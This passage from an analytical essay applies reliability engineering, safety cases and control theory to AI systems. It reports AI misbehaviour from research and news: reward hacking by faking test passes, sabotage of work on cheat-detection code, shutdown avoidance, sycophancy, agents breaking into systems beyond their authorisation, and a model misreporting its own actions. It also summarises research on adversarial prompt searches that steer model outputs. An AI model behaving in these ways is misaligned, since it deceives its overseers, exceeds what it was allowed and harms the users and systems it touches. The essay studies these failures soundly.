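| Game-playing agent | Collect the coin | Touching the coin | Ran to the right-hand end of the level |
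| Coding model | Programs that work | Passing the tests | Sometimes faked a pass |
| Chatbot | Honest, useful answers | Several signals, including users' thumbs-up | Flattered its users |

The first row comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward matched the developers' purpose, but getting the coin and running to the right had always earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels made the error much rarer, so the problem was easy to remedy once someone had noticed the ambiguity.

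One could argue, in Millikan's terms, that training kept the habit of running right because it led to coins, so an agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning. That seems fair, but it would not have helped anyone predict where the agent would go.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, would object to saying that this agent pursues anything, because on this view only living agents have goals of their own, and artefacts get theirs from makers and users. Dennett would accept saying that the agent has a goal if treating it that way gave accurate predictions. Someone who has to control the system does not need to settle this dispute. "It is trying to reach the right-hand end" predicted what happened when the coin moved, and "it is trying to get the coin" did not, whether or not either is literally true.

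In the second row the reward itself is wrong, and the result is reward hacking. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can earn the reward by ending the test run early with an exit code that signals success. This is a fault by the developer's standard, but by the standard of selection it is the trick's function, because training kept the trick for doing it. The valve had the same function whether judged by its designer's intentions or by its history.

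Models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a test, and the model then gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down. Those examples were artificial, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks that the company knew could be exploited. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. When it was asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

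When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similarly, in the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code did little harm when a user had asked for insecure code. What a model learns from an action evidently depends partly on the purpose the surrounding text gives it.

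Reward hacking need not be permanent. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced it more than any other failure, though they worked on small models and had benchmarks for the specific hacks.

### Goals that nobody specified

A system may also pursue goals that nobody asked for, because they help it achieve other goals. AI researchers call these instrumental goals, and the usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that they are features to manage rather than faults to eliminate.

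Aristotle held that an acorn has its own tendency to become an oak, while a bed is for sleeping only because people make and use it that way. Once people choose that end, it requires certain features, such as a roughly horizontal surface. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment. If training rewards long-term planning and resources are scarce where the system runs, acquiring resources can become necessary in the same way, although nobody specified it. Other unplanned behaviour arises by accident, from a combination of circumstances that no single designer had considered.

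This is a sensible account of purpose and objective, and it explains why the ends imposed at different levels can conflict. It works less well for CoinRun, where the agent learned to run right although no developer, user or reward imposed that end. A carpenter arranges the wood into the form that the bed's purpose requires, but training only scores the result, so a network can acquire a different tendency that scores equally well.

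The conclusion that instrumental goals are "not bugs" is also hasty. Fourie grants that an artefact can malfunction relative to what people intended while operating according to its actual structure. The jammed valve malfunctions in this way, and so would a system that acquired resources its developers meant it to leave alone. Both are faults by the developers' standard, even if the second is much harder to remove. Whether instrumental goals are necessary also depends on the system's end and setting. A program with ten seconds to answer a question has little use for more servers, for example, and Fourie's own suggestion of shortening a system's planning horizon implies the same dependence.

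### Writing the purpose down

AI companies have begun to publish what their models are for. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic also uses it in training. The case for such documents is that, somewhat like the valve's data sheet, they give people a standard for calling behaviour faulty that doesn't depend on the training score and that outsiders can hold the company to.

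The chatbot in the table shows both the value and the limits of writing down what a system is for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, so there was no dispute that this was a fault. But OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery, and that none of its tests before release had specifically measured sycophancy.

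A stated purpose is often difficult to turn into a test. It is easy to check whether a valve "opens at 6 bar", but "genuinely helpful" is what Stoica and colleagues would call a statement specification (what the system should do) without a solution specification (how to check that it did). Two careful readers can disagree about whether a blunt reply to a grieving user is genuinely helpful. If the developer trains the model on graders' verdicts about whether its replies follow a document describing its purpose, those verdicts become a new objective, and the model can learn to satisfy the graders rather than follow the document.

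Houkes and Vermaas require good grounds for believing that an object can do what its plan needs. For a model, those grounds have to come from tests or from knowledge of how the model works. A published constitution does not provide them, just as a "6 bar" stamp on a valve does not if nobody has tested the design.

These documents also describe only the whole system. The plumber knows what the tank, the valve and the spring inside the valve are each for, and can trace a fault from one to the next. When a model flatters its users, its developer can point to the sentence in the document that the model violates and describe what a repaired model would do, but no document lists the part that failed.

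## Predicting behaviour from structure and from tests

A plumber can have two kinds of reasons to expect a relief valve to open at 6 bar. One is a model of how the valve works. If a spring presses a disc of one square centimetre onto its seat with a force of 60 newtons, water at 6 bar pushes back with the same force, so the valve opens just above that pressure. The other is a record of tests, for example 50 valves that all opened at about 6 bar.

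The model and the record support different predictions. With the model, the plumber can work out that a valve with a 90-newton spring would open at 9 bar, even if nobody has ever fitted such a spring. The record is no help there. But if the record includes valves that spent ten years in hard water, it reflects the effects of limescale, which the model leaves out. For learned systems, people mostly have to rely on the record.

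### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This drops to 5% when $np$ reaches about 3, so after $n$ tests without a failure

$$p < \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{(approximately, at 95\% confidence)}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance if the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$. A developer whose chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 300 tests can therefore claim a rate below 1%. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

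The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To establish this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take some 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, which raises the chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet.

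Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also asked whether programmers could save time by fixing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

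Littlewood and Strigini put the problem another way. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, this gives a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Much higher confidence must be based on something other than the test record.

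### What structure adds, and where it stops

Knowledge of a system's structure can supply such a reason. Suppose an aircraft has two electronic channels, either of which is enough to fly it, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is the product of their individual chances, or one in ten billion. The manufacturer then only has to test a single channel against the rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 hours of testing, or about four months with 100 copies.

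The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. This is a reasonable assumption for hardware that fails from wear when the channels have separate casings and power supplies, though Butler and Finelli note that nobody can prove or test it at these levels. Independence is a bad assumption for design faults. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program, written by different people from the same specification. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

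One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose each version has an even chance of getting one input in 1,000 wrong, and all the versions handle every other input correctly. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in four million. Instead they fail together on one in 4,000, a thousand times as often. A company that uses one language model to check another's answers presumably faces the same problem, since models trained on similar text are likely to do badly on the same questions.

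The aviation industry never solved this problem for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the one-in-a-billion target excludes software faults, and regulators look instead at how the manufacturer developed and checked the code. Structure therefore gives designed systems less of an advantage than the valve example suggests. Programmers can read the code and reason about it, but they can't credibly estimate the chance that they have overlooked something.

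### Tests that resemble use

All the calculations from test records assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of what the program will meet in use, and that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. For example, testing the sorting networks on more random lists would have improved their record without revealing that some of them failed on consecutive numbers.

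The assumption is especially weak for chatbots. Some users search for prompts that produce forbidden answers, so prompts that work are overrepresented in actual use. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a risk that Chen and colleagues guarded against in their experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.

### The loss curve

In one respect, large networks are remarkably predictable. Training a language model lowers its loss, which measures how little probability the model assigns to the words that actually come next in a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss $L$ falls smoothly as the amount of computation $C$ increases, provided the developers also enlarge the model and its training data in step:

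$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant estimated from the results. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computation. Later versions of the formula add a constant to account for the part of language that no model can predict, because writers often have several good ways to continue a sentence.

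OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a demanding test of such a law. Soon after GPT-4's training run started, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from a curve fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

A prediction like this doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network, just as one can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. But the loss doesn't show what the model has learned. A small drop could mean that the model has become slightly better at punctuation, or that it has learned some chemistry.

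Broad measures of ability have also followed fairly steady trends. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best score rose from about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the latest models are close to it.

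Epoch also found that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. Extrapolating from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 at the older pace of roughly 8 points a year would have given about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low. The steady growth is an observed pattern, and there is no theory for predicting when it will end or change speed.

Scores on individual tests can change much more abruptly than the index. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score the ARC Prize Foundation reported when the benchmark launched in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 99.9%, which comes from a different setup.

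### Why particular abilities are harder to foresee

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, which seemed to be absent in small language models and present in large ones. The examples caused some alarm, because if abilities appear suddenly, researchers can't use tests on small models to predict what a larger one will do.

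Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring produced many of the jumps. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others, its score is $q^5$. As $q$ improves from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The score therefore stays near zero through much of a gradual improvement in $q$, then rises quickly.

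This explains some of the surprises and suggests that they could be avoided by measuring $q$ in small models and calculating the score from it. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, and later researchers found that some jumps remain under more lenient scoring.

The argument about emergence was partly about how common such cases are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. It checked whether the score on each task followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, since such a line can be extended to predict the scores of larger models. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

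Small changes to the experiment also affected the results. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean line in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. In another comparison, which of two training datasets did better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

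The 39% comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not a general probability that a forecast will succeed. A sharp but orderly jump also counts as a failure in that figure, because such a curve is hard to extend before the jump. In the second study, the yes-or-no test BoolQ seemed to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, so better experiments would probably remove some of the disorder. Lourie and colleagues compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how.

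*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have matching abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. A developer can therefore learn a lot about one model from another with the same loss. But the next large model is interesting because its loss will be lower than any so far, and developers cannot use this result to predict which abilities will come with that loss.

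### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Developers also want to predict rare bad behaviour, such as a dangerous answer that a model gives to one prompt in 100,000. The rule of three uses little of the information from their tests, because it counts only whether each test failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how close each test came to failing.

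This is possible because a language model's output is partly random. The same prompt might lead to a refusal 9,999 times and to instructions for making chlorine gas once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of the bad answer the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the danger usually comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

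Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. It serves as an estimate for the worst of $n$ prompts. Extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate $A$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then extend the curve. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the left side by the same factor. The table uses invented figures with a factor of two-thirds.

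| Number of prompts, $n$ | $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ | Chance of a bad answer to the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tests |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, some with as few as 100 test prompts, the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all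 the scores instead of focusing on the highest, was typically off by a factor of 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is often good enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model or fix it first. A greater weakness is that, to save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

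The overall risk can also be high when every prompt looks safe. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason this kind of forecast is hard for conventional software. A bridge engineer can load a bridge until it begins to bend and estimate how much more it would bear. A program has no comparable warning signs, because it fails on specific combinations of events rather than under too much measurable stress. A language model's probabilities do provide a measurable scale, so its rare failures may be easier to forecast than an ordinary program's.

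The method still needs somebody to name the bad behaviour in advance, and it assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, while the most popular models answer billions of prompts a day.

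### Proof

Some researchers want stronger assurance than a forecast. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a certificate that anyone can audit. Producing the certificate requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The proof may establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning that treats the rest of the world as one of the components.

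The proposal is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the proof can be about a program the network writes rather than the network itself. An AI system could write a control program and a proof that the program is correct, and a small, trusted checker could examine the proof even if the network remained completely opaque.

Some programs have already been proved to match their specifications. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. In 2009 an Australian team finished a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, match their specification.

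Critics doubt that the approach extends from programs to the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is a statement about symbols, and that no model of the human body, for example, is accurate enough to prove a treatment harmless. Even with a perfect model, the prover would need measurements of the actual patient. Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same difficulty for ordinary software, where a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. If the description is wrong, the proof can't be used to estimate the real failure rate.

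The seriousness of this problem depends on the task. For the aircraft on the taxiway, the specification is a line on the ground and the model describes how a wheeled vehicle moves, so a useful guarantee is achievable. For "Do not manipulate the user", there is no precise specification and no model of the user's mind. Supporters can fairly argue that proof would be worth having for power grids and software even if it never covers conversation, but conversation is a large part of what people use AI for.

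### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use and gives evidence for every step of the argument. The evidence can include proofs, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written such cases for decades. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claim has to be explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

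In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI system is safe into types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it would not cause one even if it could. They add a further type for the future, in which people defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it is ceasing to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and develop attacks on them by itself.

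A case for such a model therefore has to rest on safeguards and on how the model behaves. OpenAI's launch announcement offers some evidence about behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face during a test, so the company built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

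The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute tested the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises, also without OpenAI's standard safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes went ahead after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

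GPT-5.5 made no such attacks, but the institute had tested it in fewer runs. If there had been 30, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its true rate at 10%, which is higher than Sol's rate.

Neither result refutes the other, because the tests posed different tasks. But a safety case that cited only OpenAI's 0% would support a much narrower claim than "the model stays within its authorisation". Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They also calculated that a good development record and a clean test together justify only a little more confidence than either does alone. A safety case is valuable because it makes the argument easier to criticise, but it can't make modest evidence strong.

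### GPT-6.1 Astra

Engineers often gain confidence in a new product by changing little from a proven version. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. It planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that tests of the finished model found it sometimes went beyond its task without checking back and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper's report did not name.

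Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody can measure how similar two pieces of software are, or how much a good record for one should raise confidence in the next. The problem is worse for a trained network. When programmers revise a conventional program, they can list the lines they changed and concentrate their checks there. Further training can alter every weight in a network, and the version number doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed.

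Some of the trouble may have been broadly foreseeable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that has learned to keep going might also keep going past a limit. In Suh's terms, the two behaviours are coupled. But OpenAI had no design matrix for calculating how much a given gain in persistence would reduce obedience, so it had to train the model and measure the effect.

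The tests found these faults before any customer did because OpenAI was by then looking for this kind of misbehaviour, after a summer of incidents. It had no such test for flattery when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model is again rated "Critical" in cybersecurity and is the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests. InfoCity does not mention whether the new model stays within its instructions any better than the one OpenAI shelved.

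## Controlling a system through inputs and feedback

OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by measuring them, because it could not calculate them in advance. People control many things they can't predict in detail or take apart. A rider can control a horse without knowing how its muscles work. Control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines and other changing systems, can be used to state more exactly when such control is possible.

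### One input, two quantities

Control theorists describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that determines what it will do next if nobody interferes. For a car on a straight road, the state might be its position and speed. A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any starting state to any other. It is observable if someone can work out its state by watching its outputs. In the simplest case, the state $x$ changes at the rate

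$$x' = Ax + Bu$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ describes the effect of the input $u$. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman found a test for such systems. If the state has $n$ numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the columns of $(B, AB, \ldots, A^{n-1}B)$ point in $n$ independent directions, or in other words when this matrix has rank $n$.

Suppose the state has two numbers that grow by themselves, the second at twice the rate of the first, so $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$. There is a single input. If it pushes both numbers equally, $B = (1, 1)$. If it pushes only the first, $B = (1, 0)$. The two test matrices are

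$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank 2, so the system with $B = (1, 1)$ is controllable. The right matrix has rank 1, so the system with $B = (1, 0)$ is not controllable, and its second number grows whatever the operator does.

One input can steer two numbers even when it always pushes both, because the numbers grow at different rates and so the timing of a push matters. If both grew at the same rate, the input could never change the gap between them, and the system would fail the test. The textbook example is a cart with two upright poles hinged to it. Moving the cart can balance a long pole and a short one together, but not two equal poles that lean at different angles.

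A system therefore doesn't need separate parts to be controllable. The system with $B = (1, 1)$ passes the test even though it is thoroughly coupled in Suh's terms. But the test requires knowing $A$ and $B$, which nobody has in this form for a language model. Passing also shows only that a suitable input exists, and that input may be impossible to find or to apply in practice.

Observability has a matching test. An observer can work out the two numbers by watching only how their sum changes, but can't learn anything about the second by watching only the first. A developer can record every activation in a network, so the network is fully observable in this technical sense. But recording the activations doesn't show what they mean, which was Soares's objection to calling networks white boxes. A user who sees only a chatbot's text has less information than the developer.

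### Correcting errors as they appear

Under open-loop control, an operator uses a model of the system to choose the input in advance and doesn't check the result. Under closed-loop control, the operator measures the output and uses the error to adjust the input.

Suppose someone wants a room to be 20°C warmer than the air outside and believes that each kilowatt of heating adds 5°C. The open-loop choice is 4 kilowatts. But the room is draughty and each kilowatt really adds only 4°C, so the room settles 4°C short. With a thermometer, the same person sees the shortfall and, still using the wrong figure, adds 0.8 kilowatts. The room is now 0.8°C short. Another correction leaves it 0.16°C short. If $g$ is the true effect of a kilowatt and $\hat g$ is the assumed effect, each round changes the error to

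$$e_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{g}{\hat g}\right) e_{\text{old}}$$

The error shrinks as long as $g/\hat g$ is between 0 and 2, so the model can be badly wrong provided it has the direction of the effect right and the true effect is less than twice the assumed one. If each kilowatt really added 12°C, each error would be 1.4 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

Feedback also corrects for things that are not in the model at all, such as an open window. It has costs, though. It acts only after something has gone wrong, and it needs a measurement of the right quantity and enough time to respond, which Perrow's tightly coupled systems may not allow. (Goodfire's complaint that ordinary training is open-loop is about the missing measurement.)

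### Whether a regulator needs a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gave cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a slogan. If the title were literally true, it would be hard to control a network without understanding it, but the paper's theorem is weaker than the title suggests.

Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by how little the outcome varies, or more exactly by its entropy. They showed that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds in the same way to the same condition of the system. For example, a gardener might keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature by opening the roof in hot weather, leaving it ajar in mild weather and shutting it in the cold. These habits are a "model" of the weather in the sense that each kind of weather corresponds to one position of the roof. The gardener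 could follow these rules without knowing any meteorology. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a greenhouse that stays at 50°C scores as well as one that stays at 20°C.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth says the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics, because modeling a system usually means reconstructing the values of its variables, which the original theorem doesn't require. He proves a modified theorem in which a regulator must reconstruct them, but only if its information has to pass through a bottleneck. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original theorem also excludes good regulators that are more complicated than necessary.

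Virgo and colleagues offer a theorem that does cover them all, for systems that move in discrete steps without randomness. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its surroundings together have some set of acceptable conditions that they never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always describe the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as its sensors respond. But the beliefs may be trivial. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C might be described as believing only that the temperature is somewhere in that range. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer attributes these beliefs and that a different observer might attribute others.

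None of this shows that developers must understand a network's internals to control it. The owner of the draughty room needed to know only the direction of an effect and its rough size. With networks, however, developers can fail to predict even the direction. For example, users' thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Prompts as inputs

In 2023 researchers began to apply these definitions to language models. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues believed their paper, *Taming AI Bots* (2023), was the first to do so formally. They treated a chatbot as a system whose state changes with each word, and argued mathematically that a user could bring it to any meaning, under their assumptions about how well the model has been trained. Their experiments tested only some of those assumptions.

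The result is alarming as well as reassuring, because a skilled adversary can use prompts to steer a controllable chatbot into any state, including those its developer wants to rule out. Soatto and colleagues suggest that the developer can add safeguards that turn the model away before it reaches undesirable states, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. The user then controls the model only within limits that the developer sets.

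In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested how well prompts can control a language model's output. They defined the state as all the text so far, the input as any text the user adds, and the output as the latest text. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens (words or word fragments) from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a program search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model produce the target. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all long out of date.

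The search succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. When the researchers picked targets from the whole range of likelihoods, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. In some cases, four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. So a developer who has trained a model until a dangerous answer is extremely improbable can't conclude that no prompt will produce it.

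Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on a single attention layer. The existing text contributes to the layer's output. If the part of this contribution at right angles to the target output is larger than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel it. The number $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the largest allowed size of the inputs. The limit grows with $k$, so the proof rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. Nobody had extended the proof to a whole network, and the experiments covered only one token of output.

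### Apple's controllability test

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple, turns the idea into a test for whole conversations with language models or image generators. The starting state is the opening of a conversation, and the inputs are the user's later messages, though steering vectors would also count. After each message, the model produces a new text or picture, and a program measures one attribute of it, such as its length or formality.

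The reachable set contains every value of the attribute that some sequence of messages can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening, or from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of them. For example, if the user can get a five-word sentence from three of four possible openings, then five words is in the controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$ but not for any smaller $\alpha$.

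Nobody can try every message, so the researchers sample. They divide the attribute's range into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that a random message hits with a probability below $p$. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$, then $m$ independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

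$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For ten bins and $\delta = p = 0.05$, the fraction is $\log 0.005 / \log 0.95 = 103.3$, so 104 conversations are enough. A single bin would need 59, consistent with the rule of three. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it works equally well for a network, a payroll program or an animal.

That covers one opening. To estimate the controllable set, the researchers sample $k$ openings and keep only the values that all of them reached. They need

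$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, this comes to 57 openings. But a 5% chance of error at each of 57 openings would leave almost no confidence in the whole result. Cutting it to 0.1% raises the number of conversations per opening from 104 to 180, for a total of 10,260 and an overall confidence of about 90%.

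The researchers tested three small language models on four simple tasks, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and up to five turns. The table shows how much of the desired range was controllable when the user's first message included five worked examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a requested formality | Part | All | All |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
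| Sentence with an average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Part | All | Part |

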